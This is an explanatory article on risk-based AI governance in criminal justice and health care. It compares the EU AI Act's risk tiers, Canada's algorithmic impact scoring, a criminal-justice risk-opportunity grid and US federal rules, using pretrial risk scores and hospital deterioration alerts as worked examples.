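# Risk-based AI governance in criminal justice and health care

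## What risk-based AI governance is and where it came from

Risk-based AI governance is an approach to regulating artificial intelligence in which the people who build and use a system have more duties the more harm it could do. For example, they have many duties if the system influences whether someone goes to jail, but few or none if it filters spam. The approach now shapes laws, technical standards and professional guidance. It is particularly important in criminal justice and health care, where people can lose their liberty or their lives because of an error.

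Suppose a judge must decide whether to release an arrested man before his trial. She has a pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely he is to miss court or be rearrested if she releases him. COMPAS, a commercial product, is the best known of the risk scores in US courts. Suppose also that a hospital uses an algorithm to choose which of tens of thousands of patients will get one of a few hundred places in a programme of extra nursing care for the chronically ill.

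A typical risk-based framework would treat both uses as serious. Before adopting the score, the court would write an impact assessment explaining whom the system could harm and how the court will limit that harm. The company selling the score would supply evidence of how accurate it is, and for whom. The judge would exercise human oversight, meaning she would have the information, time, training and authority to reject the score. The defendant would learn that a score existed and how to dispute it. The hospital would check that equally sick patients from different groups have the same chance of a place. It would also protect the medical records that feed the algorithm, monitor actual enrolment, and name someone with the power to switch the system off. Whether any of this is compulsory depends on the framework and the country.

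### Basic terms

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), broadly defines an AI system as an engineered system that pursues given objectives by producing outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, that affect the physical or digital world. NIST adapted the definition partly from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. In September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents. As Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?*, the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new name covers the same systems.

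Such a broad definition covers very different software. *Principles for the Use of AI in Criminal Justice* (2025), written by a task force at the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan US think tank, therefore separates simple checklists, which anyone can audit, from complex systems that learn from data or interpret ambiguous inputs. Automated warrant checks count as simple, while facial recognition and machine-learning risk assessments count as complex, and the task force wants proportionally more oversight for the complex systems. The extra oversight is sensible because hidden errors last longer, but complexity is a poor guide to how much harm an error does. Many pretrial risk scores are short checklists that add up points for age and past convictions, and a wrong total can keep a person in jail just as a neural network's wrong output can.

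Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A scheduling tool that double-books a clinic room every week poses little risk because the error, though frequent, is trivial. A release score can pose a greater risk even if it rarely fails. If a fault wrongly detains one defendant in 1,000 for 30 days, the expected harm is 0.03 days of jail per case, or 300 days over 10,000 cases. This arithmetic works only when both likelihood and severity are known and harms can be measured in a common unit, and there is no accepted way to convert days in jail into missed diagnoses. Most regulators therefore use categories. A risk tier is a class of AI uses grouped by possible harm, with its own set of duties or a ban. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has tiers ranging from prohibited practices to uses it does not restrict. A high-risk system belongs to the tier with the heaviest duties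 short of a ban.

The duties are divided between the provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In the examples above, the company that sells the risk score is a provider and the court is a deployer. A hospital that builds its own algorithm is both. The division matters because the provider knows what data went into the model, but only the deployer can see what its staff do with the output.

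Frameworks also differ in how many sectors they cover and whether they are legally binding. A general (or horizontal) law applies to AI across many sectors, while a sector rule covers one field, such as medical devices or policing. Breaking a binding law carries penalties or other legal consequences. A voluntary framework has only the force that organisations, buyers or courts choose to give it. Al-Maamari (2025), in *Between Innovation and Oversight*, contrasts the EU, which has a binding general law, with the United States, where separate agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate AI within their own fields. NIST's framework is general but voluntary, and the Council on Criminal Justice's principles are voluntary and cover one sector.

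### The four pillars

Most of the duties in these frameworks concern accountability, transparency, fairness or security. Accountability means that identifiable people or organisations answer for what a system does and must put right the harm it causes. Transparency, as NIST (2023) describes it, is how much information about a system and its outputs reaches the people who deal with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. Fairness concerns equality between people and groups, and requires organisations to find and limit harmful bias and discrimination. Security is protection against unauthorised access and use, so that data stay confidential, models intact and systems available.

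The pillars depend on one another. NIST observes that accountability presupposes transparency, since a defendant cannot hold anyone to account for a score he has never heard of. But transparency does not guarantee the other pillars, since a court could publish every detail of a score that is inaccurate and unfair. NIST also advises developers and deployers to consider adjusting their transparency and accountability practices in proportion when life and liberty are at stake, as they are in hospitals and courtrooms.

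Other lists divide the subject differently. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. They are not legally binding, but governments well beyond the organisation's membership have endorsed them, and Al-Maamari describes them as a basis for cooperation between countries. The table compares the four pillars with the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI and the two American lists.

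| Pillar | NIST | OECD principles | Council on Criminal Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability | Democratic and accountable |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency and explainability | No separate principle; mostly under "democratic and accountable" |
| Fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Fair and just |
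| Security | Secure and resilient | Robustness, security and safety | Confidential and secure |
| What the list adds | Validity and reliability, safety, privacy | Safety, privacy, inclusive growth and well-being | Safety and reliability, effectiveness, privacy |

The added principles of privacy, safety and effectiveness cover problems that the others miss. Privacy differs from security because a hospital can keep intruders out of its records and still infer from them things its patients never agreed to reveal. Safety covers physical injury, which matters more for an insulin pump than for a courtroom scoring tool. Effectiveness may be the most useful addition. The Council on Criminal Justice holds that an AI system must demonstrably outperform the existing alternatives, or match them at lower cost. Without that test, a court could buy a scoring tool with a clear chain of responsibility, a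 published formula, equal error rates across groups and excellent security that predicts no better than the judge did alone.

NIST also offers a method with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital following it would first govern by setting policies and deciding who is responsible for the algorithm. It would map the setting by identifying which patients the algorithm ranks, what the ranking is for and who loses out if it is wrong. It would measure by testing accuracy, overall and for separate groups of patients, and manage by acting on the results, whether by repairing, restricting or withdrawing the algorithm. NIST does not intend the functions as a checklist or a strict sequence. Governing is part of all the others, and the work continues for as long as the system is in use.

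The framework has no legal tiers, and each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. It also does not settle conflicts between the pillars. For instance, stripping personal details from sparse data can protect privacy but make predictions less accurate, which may in turn affect fairness. According to NIST, analysis can show how large such a trade-off is, but the choice depends on values, and an organisation should make it openly and be able to justify it. This is reasonable for a voluntary document, but it means that two hospitals could follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same algorithm.

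The 2023 text of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, version 1.0, is still current. NIST describes it as under revision on the framework's home page but had released no replacement by early December 2026, although some websites have announced an "AI RMF 2.0". NIST has published supplementary material, including a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It is unclear how much this will change the fairness pillar. The 2023 text explains fairness partly in terms of equity, so that passage is an obvious candidate for rewriting, but anti-discrimination statutes do not depend on NIST's wording.

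### Origins in older risk regulation

Regulators sorted products by danger long before they began regulating algorithms. In 1976 the US Congress created three classes of medical device, so an elastic bandage faces light general controls, while a pacemaker needs approval before it can be sold. Environmental agencies similarly came to inspect sites more often if a failure there would do the most damage.

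Risk-based regulation took hold in Britain in the 1990s as a general philosophy of government. Fry (2025) writes in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that policymakers of the time saw a crisis of over-regulation, and that risk-based methods promised to let regulators with too little time and money concentrate on the worst dangers, while businesses that posed little danger could get on with their work. People still make both arguments for sorting AI systems into tiers by risk. An agency with ten inspectors cannot examine every hospital's appointment software, and trying to would leave less time for the software that reads scans. The approach was partly deregulatory from the start, which helps explain why industry often prefers it to uniform rules.

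Fry takes a list of five tasks that any risk-based regulator must perform from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin. The regulator must define who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into categories, and assign institutions and resources to each category. Even the first task is contentious for a pretrial score, because the main error to avoid could be releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime, which harms the public, or jailing someone who would have returned to court without trouble, which harms the defendant. A regulator who counts only one of these errors will categorize the system differently from one who counts both, and careful measurement later will not correct that choice.

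Risk-based AI governance inherited two models, one from food safety and one from finance. After the mad cow disease scandal, European meat regulators required farmers and abattoirs to share information about hazards, and inspectors now look more closely at any animal or carcass that shows signs of danger. Australia's financial regulator, which adopted risk-based supervision in 1999, instead expects firms to police themselves through "three lines of defence": business managers own the risks they create, specialist risk staff challenge them, and independent reviewers check the whole arrangement. Laws that sort AI systems into risk tiers resemble meat inspection, because an outside authority directs scrutiny to the dangerous cases, while NIST's four functions are closer to a bank's internal controls. The EU AI Act combines the two models by sorting systems into tiers and requiring providers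 of high-risk systems to run their own risk management system.

In food safety, one of the older fields of risk-based regulation, Fry notes that EU countries under the same law measure and evaluate risk in considerably different ways, and concludes that "risk-based" is a loose label for a group of related practices. Two regulators can therefore use the same risk tiers and still treat the same product differently.

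Before legislators applied risk regulation to AI, the debate focused on ethics. In Al-Maamari's account, it produced broad statements about fairness, transparency and accountability. Commercial use of AI then outpaced these statements, and controversies over hiring software and police facial recognition persuaded many researchers and campaigners that voluntary principles were too weak. Risk regulation gave legislators a ready-made way to turn principles into duties without imposing the same burden on all software. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

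Fry doubts that the transfer works. Calculating a risk requires some idea of how probable and how bad an outcome is, and she argues that neither can be calculated for some AI technologies. In her view, these technologies present deep uncertainty, and calling it "risk" makes it sound more precise than it is. The objection is stronger for some systems than for others. Courts record missed hearings and rearrests, so an evaluator can estimate how often a pretrial score errs, at least among the people whom judges released. Risk is much harder to estimate when a hospital gives its staff a general-purpose AI, a model that users can prompt to do many tasks, because nobody can list in advance what they will ask it to do. Fry also objects that any definition of risk reflects a judgement about whose interests matter, and that marginalised groups seldom make that judgement. This objection applies to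 both kinds of system, and better data will not resolve it.

### The rights-based alternative

The main alternative to risk-based governance is rights-based governance, which starts from the person affected. A guide on the Digital Regulation Platform, a resource for policymakers, describes rights-based frameworks as resting on international human rights law and putting fundamental freedoms, non-discrimination and democratic safeguards first. Under this approach, some protections apply at any level of risk. For example, European data protection law lets a patient have an error in her personal data corrected whether the data are used for a cancer diagnosis or a mailing list. In 2023 the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed adding a right to a second opinion on an AI diagnosis, to remedy what they see as the inadequacy of risk-based regulation.

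Risk-based and rights-based approaches disagree about whether benefits to some people can justify harm to others. A pretrial score might let a county release hundreds more people each year with no rise in crime, but if its workings are secret, the few defendants it wrongly marks as dangerous cannot challenge it. Someone who thinks purely in terms of risk may accept the score because it reduces total harm. A defender of rights will not, because each of those defendants was owed a hearing on the evidence against him, regardless of how many others benefit.

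Rights also have practical weaknesses. They give an agency little guidance on where to send its inspectors, and they often depend on a complaint from someone who may not know that an algorithm was involved. For example, a patient whom a hospital's algorithm passes over for extra care is not told. Risk tiers do better here because they put duties on providers and deployers before anyone has been hurt.

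Few frameworks are purely risk-based or purely rights-based. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty grounded in human rights, lets governments scale their measures to the severity and probability of harm. The Council on Criminal Justice accepts that criminal justice involves many trade-offs among goals such as public safety and efficiency, and asks officials to make them openly. But it does not allow officials to trade away constitutional protections, due process, human dignity or the ban on unlawful discrimination, whatever benefit a system might bring.

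## How an AI system is assigned to a risk tier

Regulators use four main methods to assign an AI system to a tier. They can list the risky uses, add up points, weigh risk against benefit in a grid, or presume that certain uses are risky until an agency shows otherwise. The same system can fall into different tiers depending on the method. Two examples are the pretrial risk score that a county court uses when deciding whom to release and the deterioration alert, hospital software that reads patients' vital signs and laboratory results and warns nurses when someone is likely to become critically ill. Both can do serious harm if they are wrong, but several of the schemes have no legal force over either system.

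### A list: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has four risk tiers. The top tier consists of banned practices. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second tier is high-risk systems, which providers may sell if they meet detailed requirements. The third is limited-risk systems such as chatbots, whose providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The bottom tier covers everything else, including spam filters, and carries almost no duties.

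A system can be high-risk by two routes. One is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Under recital 52 of the Act, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, a use belongs on the list if it poses a high risk of harm, given the harm's possible severity and its probability. Legislators therefore judged the risk once for a whole class of systems, so nobody has to judge it again for each product.

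The other route covers AI in regulated products and has two conditions, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as the medical-device rules. That law must also require an independent body to assess the product.

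Under either route, classification depends on the use that the provider intends. The Commission judges that intention from the provider's instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents taken together. A company that promotes a chatbot for every task in a courthouse cannot avoid the high-risk tier with one line in its terms of service forbidding use in bail decisions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement is a requirement for high-risk systems but has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, even if a person makes the final decision.

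Deployers can also change a system's classification. A hospital that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to predict which patients will deteriorate may take on the provider's duties, because it has given the system a new and riskier purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Some Annex III systems can escape the high-risk tier through Article 6(3), which exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the example of a system that does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers four kinds of work:

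- narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
- improving something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a report;
- looking for patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result;
- preparatory tasks, such as translating a file that an official will then assess.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. A system that profiles people, by automatically processing personal data to evaluate them or predict their behaviour, never qualifies.

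The EU AI Act does not apply to a US county court if nobody in the EU uses its risk score, but it would apply if a court in Lisbon adopted a similar one. Annex III lists systems that assess a person's risk of offending on behalf of law enforcement authorities, and systems that help judges apply the law to the facts of a case. The Lisbon score would probably fall under one of these entries, depending on who used it, and would be high-risk. It would not qualify for the exemption from high-risk status because it profiles defendants. If it predicted crime solely from a person's profile or personality, the Act would ban it.

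Software that warns staff in a Lisbon hospital that a patient is deteriorating would be high-risk by the product route, because it is itself a medical device and EU law requires an outside assessment of most software that guides treatment. AI inside a larger device is harder to classify. In 2026 EU legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This would normally exclude a feature that adjusts a ventilator's screen brightness, but not one that limits air pressure.

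### When the EU duties apply

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for regulated products, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved both dates. Most of the dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, but the 2030 deadline comes from the Omnibus.

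| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
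| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the transparency duties cover synthetic content, deepfakes, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, some text on matters of public interest, and AI that interacts directly with people. They have little bearing on a risk score or a deterioration alert. The Lisbon court and hospital therefore have few duties under the AI Act for now, although data protection and medical-device law still apply.

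Legislators gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that will enforce the rules. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to have complied. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

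Older systems get further relief, because the high-risk duties will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. If a company lawfully sells even one copy of its deterioration alert before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same version to private hospitals without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even if a redesign would make the system safer or fairer. The Lisbon court's score would be exempt only temporarily, because systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design never changes.

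### A score: Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal departments use a questionnaire to assign their automated decision systems to one of four levels. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, then publishes the final result.

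The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw score, which can be at most 169. Questions about data can contribute 55 points, impact 52, the project 22, the system 17, the algorithm 15 and the type of decision 8.
2. Add up the mitigation points, which can be at most 77. They reward measures such as consultation, audit trails, checks on data quality and a way for people to challenge decisions.
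3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, subtract 15% from the raw score. Otherwise leave the raw score unchanged. The result is the current score.
4. Divide the current score by 169. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%.

The current score equals the raw score, reduced by 15% if the mitigation score is at least 61.6. In whole points, a department needs 62 mitigation points to get this reduction.

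Suppose the pretrial score receives 90 risk points on the questionnaire and a hospital's deterioration alert receives 70. These totals are invented, but the rest of the table follows from the official formula.

| System | Raw score | Mitigation score | Current score | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial score | 90 | 61 | 90 | 53.3% | III |
| Pretrial score | 90 | 62 | 76.5 | 45.3% | II |
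| Deterioration alert | 70 | 61 | 70 | 41.4% | II |
| Deterioration alert | 70 | 62 | 59.5 | 35.2% | II |

One extra mitigation point moves the pretrial score from Level III to Level II but does not change the alert's level. The credit changes the level only for systems slightly above a boundary. It can lower a system from Level III to Level II for raw scores between about 87 and 99, and from Level IV to Level III for raw scores between about 129 and 149. A system with all 169 risk points would remain at Level IV because 85% of the maximum is still within the top band.

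Some requirements, including the type of peer review and how far people must be involved in decisions, become stricter at higher levels. The credit encourages departments to plan safeguards early, but it can also let them avoid one safeguard by adopting others. In the example, the court would have better mitigation but might face a weaker requirement for human involvement, even though the stakes for defendants had not changed.

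The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps prioritise active benefit claims give a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, based on an earlier version of the questionnaire. The tool received no credit for mitigation but was still at a low level (Level I), so it needed neither peer review nor public notice.

Only Canadian federal departments automating administrative decisions must complete the assessment. It would not bind a judge deciding bail, a provincial hospital or anyone in the United States. But the questionnaire is open-source, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* invites outsiders to use it, so a county court or hospital could complete it voluntarily.

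### A grid: the Council on Criminal Justice framework

Neither the EU's list nor Canada's levels depend on whether a system does any good. In 2026 the Council on Criminal Justice published *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice*, a voluntary framework that weighs risk against opportunity, its word for the likely benefit. An agency begins by defining the problem it wants to solve and explaining why a solution without AI would not work as well. A team that includes an operational leader, a legal expert and people who will use the system then asks six questions to screen for prohibited uses:

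1. Does it decide on someone's liberty with no possibility of substantial human review?
2. Does it weaken anyone's right to contest or appeal a decision?
3. Does it get around legal or constitutional protections, such as due process?
4. Does it track individuals in a group engaged in lawful, protected activity, or discourage such activity?
5. Does it select people by race, religion or another protected characteristic and create unjustified discriminatory effects?
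6. Does it systematically undermine human dignity, for instance by humiliating people in public?

A single "yes" stops the process until the agency documents that it has removed the problem or fully mitigated the risk. If it cannot, it should treat the system as prohibited. The pretrial score passes the first question if the judge can reject it in practice. The second question is harder to pass. If the vendor keeps the formula secret, defendants cannot properly contest their scores, so the court should obtain disclosure before continuing.

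The team next examines how complex the system is and compares it with current practice. The Council sensibly notes that using AI for an important decision does not necessarily add risk, since judges without a score also make mistakes. The team then rates the risk as low or substantial using eight questions, and one "yes" is normally enough for a substantial rating. One question covers influence on pretrial release, so the score is rated a substantial risk even if it improves on unaided judges. Any improvement counts in the opportunity rating instead, along with the quality of the evidence, the support of affected communities and users, and cost.

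The two ratings lead to one of four recommendations.

| | Substantial opportunity | Low opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| **Substantial risk** | Careful implementation, with baseline and enhanced safeguards and written approval from the head of the agency | Generally avoid |
| **Low risk** | Standard deployment, with baseline safeguards | Evaluate costs and benefits first |

Two counties considering the same pretrial score can reach different decisions if only one has good evidence that it helps. Suppose the first county has only the vendor's brochure. The opportunity is then low, and the county should generally avoid the product. The second has an independent study and a local pilot showing that judges using the score jailed fewer people without any increase in missed hearings. That county can proceed with careful implementation if the community supports the score and the cost is reasonable.

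The framework is for criminal justice agencies, so it does not cover an ordinary hospital's deterioration alert. But a jail infirmary could apply it, and would probably rate the alert as a substantial risk because the software processes sensitive health data.

### A presumption: the US federal "high-impact" category

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as civil rights, access to services, health or safety. It also lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, though an agency can rebut the presumption by documenting why a particular use does not meet the definition. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive individual safeguards for a system,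 but must report the waiver to OMB.

Unlike a list, the OMB definition lets an agency argue about the role the output plays. Under the EU's draft guidelines, having a human decision-maker does not change a system's tier. Under the OMB definition, an agency could argue that a score is not a principal basis for the decision because an official also considers a long file and an interview. This may be fair in some cases, but it is hard to check because officials may not know how much a score influenced them.

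The OMB list includes risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement, which would fit the pretrial score well, and assessments of patients' risks, which cover the deterioration alert. But the memorandum covers only federal executive agencies, so the presumption would not apply to county or federal courts. It would apply to a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs but not to a private hospital.

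### Who does the sorting

In all four schemes, the organisation that wants to sell or use the system makes the first decision about its tier, and a higher tier means more work and expense. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, notes that Canada's assessment relies on self-assessment. So do the EU exemption, the Council's grid and OMB's presumption.

Canada's instructions also require a department to choose the option with the lowest score when it does not know the answer to a question. If the vendor of a pretrial score refuses to explain how its model uses protected characteristics, the raw score can therefore be lower. Unknown answers lower the mitigation score too, which is a sensible precaution, but this affects the result only if the department loses the 15% credit. Giving unknown risks the highest score would be safer, because departments would then have a reason to find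 out.

The practical argument for self-classification is that providers know their systems best and no authority could examine every product before sale. Taxpayers also assess themselves, which works reasonably well because they must keep records and might face an audit. The EU exemption has similar checks, since national authorities can demand the provider's written assessment and a false claim leaves a written record. When EU legislators simplified the registration of exempt systems in 2026, they kept registration itself because they considered it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The argument is good if the authorities have enough staff to check the entries. Some of them started work late, so it is not yet clear how often they will check.

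### Cliff edges

Small differences near a boundary can have large consequences. In the Canadian example, one mitigation point changed the pretrial score's level. In the EU, the boundary depends instead on how the provider describes the system's purpose. The European Commission's draft guidance on policing places software that predicts where crime will happen outside the Annex III entry on potential victims of crime. Software that predicts which people will commit crimes in the same area is high-risk. But police might stop many of the same residents because of either prediction.

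Tier boundaries also give organisations an incentive to aim for the less demanding tier. A department with 61 mitigation points has a reason to look for one more, and a company with a borderline product may describe it as preparatory. Some of this is harmless or even useful, as when the extra point comes from a real safeguard, but outsiders can't easily tell a real improvement from a better-worded answer.

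Defenders of tiers can reply that any law with categories has boundaries, and that clear ones let companies know their duties in advance. Judging each system on a continuous scale would avoid sudden jumps in requirements but would be slower and less predictable. A better solution is to reduce the difference in requirements between tiers. Canada does this partly by requiring legal consultation, testing, monitoring and a route for challenging decisions at every level. The Council on Criminal Justice also has baseline safeguards for all systems. It suggests that substantial risk could begin at 4 on a scale from 1 to 10, so that moderately risky systems get the stricter treatment. Agencies will therefore sometimes spend time and money on safeguards they did not need.

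### Harms that resist scoring

Scoring harms with points makes different harms look comparable. Canada's questionnaire adds scores for effects on rights, dignity, health, economic interests and ecosystems into one total, although these harms have no common unit. Fry, drawing on Julia Black, warns that regulators who have to compare such harms may rely on their own perceptions of risk, and research has found that people's circumstances and experiences bias these perceptions.

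The questionnaire's weights show how much depends on those choices. The questions about the decision and its impact carry at most 60 of the 169 points. A system with all 60 of those points and no others would score 35.5%, which is only Level II. This is an extreme case, because real systems that threaten people's liberty would usually collect points elsewhere, particularly for using personal data. Still, the data section carries slightly more points than the impact section, and a system could reach a higher level because of the information it uses rather than what it does to people.

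Listing high-risk uses avoids the need to calculate a risk score for each system, but someone still has to judge which uses belong on the list. Fry complains that the EU AI Act's high-risk tier is a set of functions and contexts, with no clear account of how anyone calculated the probability of harm. She has a point, but a legislature can decide that jailing people by mistake is serious without a precise estimate of how often it will happen. The Commission must also review the list of high-risk uses in Annex III every year, and can add to it as evidence arrives.

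Fry also argues that calculating risk can reproduce inequality. Because marginalised groups seldom help decide whose interests count, an official scheme may put the harms that fall mainly on them in a low tier, or in none. The classification then looks objective because it came from a risk assessment, and regulators can cite that assessment to justify leaving the system alone.

The deterioration alert shows how this could happen. Suppose a hospital measures risk by counting the emergencies the alert misses, and the total is low. Suppose also that nurses record vital signs less often for patients who do not speak the local language, so the software has less information about them and warns about them later. These patients could bear most of the harm despite the low total, and the hospital's risk assessment would miss the problem unless it separated the results by language.

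Duties can be proportionate only if the measure of risk is sound, so the usual argument for risk tiers, that they spare harmless systems from heavy duties, does not answer her objection. A better reply is that an agency can include the missing interests in the method. Canada's questionnaire includes questions about people with disabilities and groups that face barriers to equality. The Council on Criminal Justice adds community representatives to the team for substantial-risk systems, and puts any system with a possible disparate impact in that category. It also gives less weight to efficiency gains when the agency benefits and individuals bear the risks of error and bias.

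These measures help, but they do not guarantee that the organisation will listen to the representatives or answer the questions honestly. Fry's argument is also largely theoretical. She acknowledges that risk-based AI governance is too new for much empirical evidence, and she does not show that a regulator without tiers would treat marginalised groups better. Officials who judge each case informally also have biases, and they leave fewer records to examine. Because Canada publishes its weights, critics can at least calculate that decision and impact together reach only Level II, and argue for changing the weights.

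## Accountability and how it is enforced

A risk tier determines which duties apply to a system, but accountability depends on who must perform each duty and what happens if nobody does. A pretrial risk score or a patient deterioration alert involves a company that builds it, a court or hospital that uses it, and a judge or nurse who acts on its output. Any of the three can cause a harmful decision, and each can plausibly blame the other two.

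### Who does what under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems according to what each organisation controls. The provider controls the design and must build a system that people can supervise, while the deployer controls the setting and must assign people to supervise it. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the list of steps a provider must complete, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the deployer's duties. The table combines these with the Act's more detailed rules on risk, data, logs and oversight.

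| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the results | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if it appears dangerous |
| Data | Train and test the system on relevant, sufficiently representative data | Make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Logs | Design the system to record events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
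| Human oversight | Make it possible for a person to understand, override and stop the system | Assign people who are able to do this |
| Before use | Check that the system meets the Act's requirements, attach the CE mark and register it | Inform affected workers; assess the impact on fundamental rights if Article 27 applies |
| After a failure | Correct, withdraw or recall the system | Inform the provider and the authorities |

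The provider's risk management continues for as long as the system is in use. Under Article 9, the provider must identify the risks of both proper use and foreseeable misuse. It removes what risks it can through design, adds controls for the rest, and gives deployers the information they need. If reports from hospitals or courts reveal a new risk, it repeats the process.

Suppose a Lisbon hospital's laboratory changes the unit in which it reports creatinine, a marker of kidney function. The new numbers are about 88 times as large, so the deterioration alert flags healthy patients as critically ill. The provider should have foreseen a change of unit and made the software reject implausible values. The hospital should have checked that the software could read the new format. The nurse should have questioned why half the ward appeared to have kidney failure. These overlapping duties gave the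 hospital three chances to avoid the problem, but they also make it harder to decide who should pay for the harm. With a log of the incoming values, investigators could at least establish that the fault lay in the data, not the model.

The Act puts no duties on individual nurses or judges, although a doctor in solo practice could have duties as a deployer. Nurses answer to their employers and professional bodies, and appeal courts can correct judges. Accountability for the final decision therefore depends mostly on law much older than AI.

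Under Article 99, a large company that breaks the duties in the table can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each EU country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so a public hospital or a court might pay nothing. Fines are therefore a more reliable deterrent for companies that sell risk scores than for courts that misuse them.

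### When a deployer changes the system

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a deployer takes on the provider's duties under Article 25(1) if it gives a chatbot a high-risk purpose, puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

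The Lisbon hospital would normally remain a deployer if it adjusted the alert's threshold within the range the instructions allow. It would probably become a provider if it retrained the model on its own patients' data and the original company had not planned for this. A court would probably also become a provider if it took a score designed for release decisions and used it in sentencing, even if nobody changed the code.

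This rule is sensible because the organisation that makes a change knows most about it, but it can also discourage improvements. Retraining an alert on local patients might make it more accurate for them, yet a hospital with few engineers may decide not to retrain it to avoid a provider's paperwork. A company can reduce this problem by including future retraining in its original assessment, since changes assessed in advance do not count as substantial.

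The original provider must normally give the new provider the technical information it needs, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that builds an alert on a general-purpose model could therefore take on all of a provider's duties without getting much of the information it needs to meet them.

### What an impact assessment contains

Some deployers must also write an impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, if the system is on the Annex III list and is not for critical infrastructure. It also covers any organisation that uses AI for credit scoring or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are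 regulated products. The Lisbon court would therefore have to assess its risk score, but the hospital would not have to assess its deterioration alert, even though a missed warning could kill someone. Medical-device law requires the manufacturer to show that the alert is safe in general, not to assess whom this hospital's use of it might harm.

An assessment must have six parts. The table gives invented entries for the Lisbon court.

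| Required content | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system | The judge sees the score at the first hearing, after reading the case file |
| For how long and how often | Every working day for two years, for about 2,000 defendants a year |
| Whom it is likely to affect | Defendants, their families and victims of crime, with particular concern for defendants who have no fixed address |
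| Specific risks of harm | Wrongly flagging about 280 defendants a year |
| Human oversight | The judge records a provisional decision before seeing the score |
| What the deployer will do if harm occurs | Offer a new hearing within 48 hours; the court's president can suspend the score |

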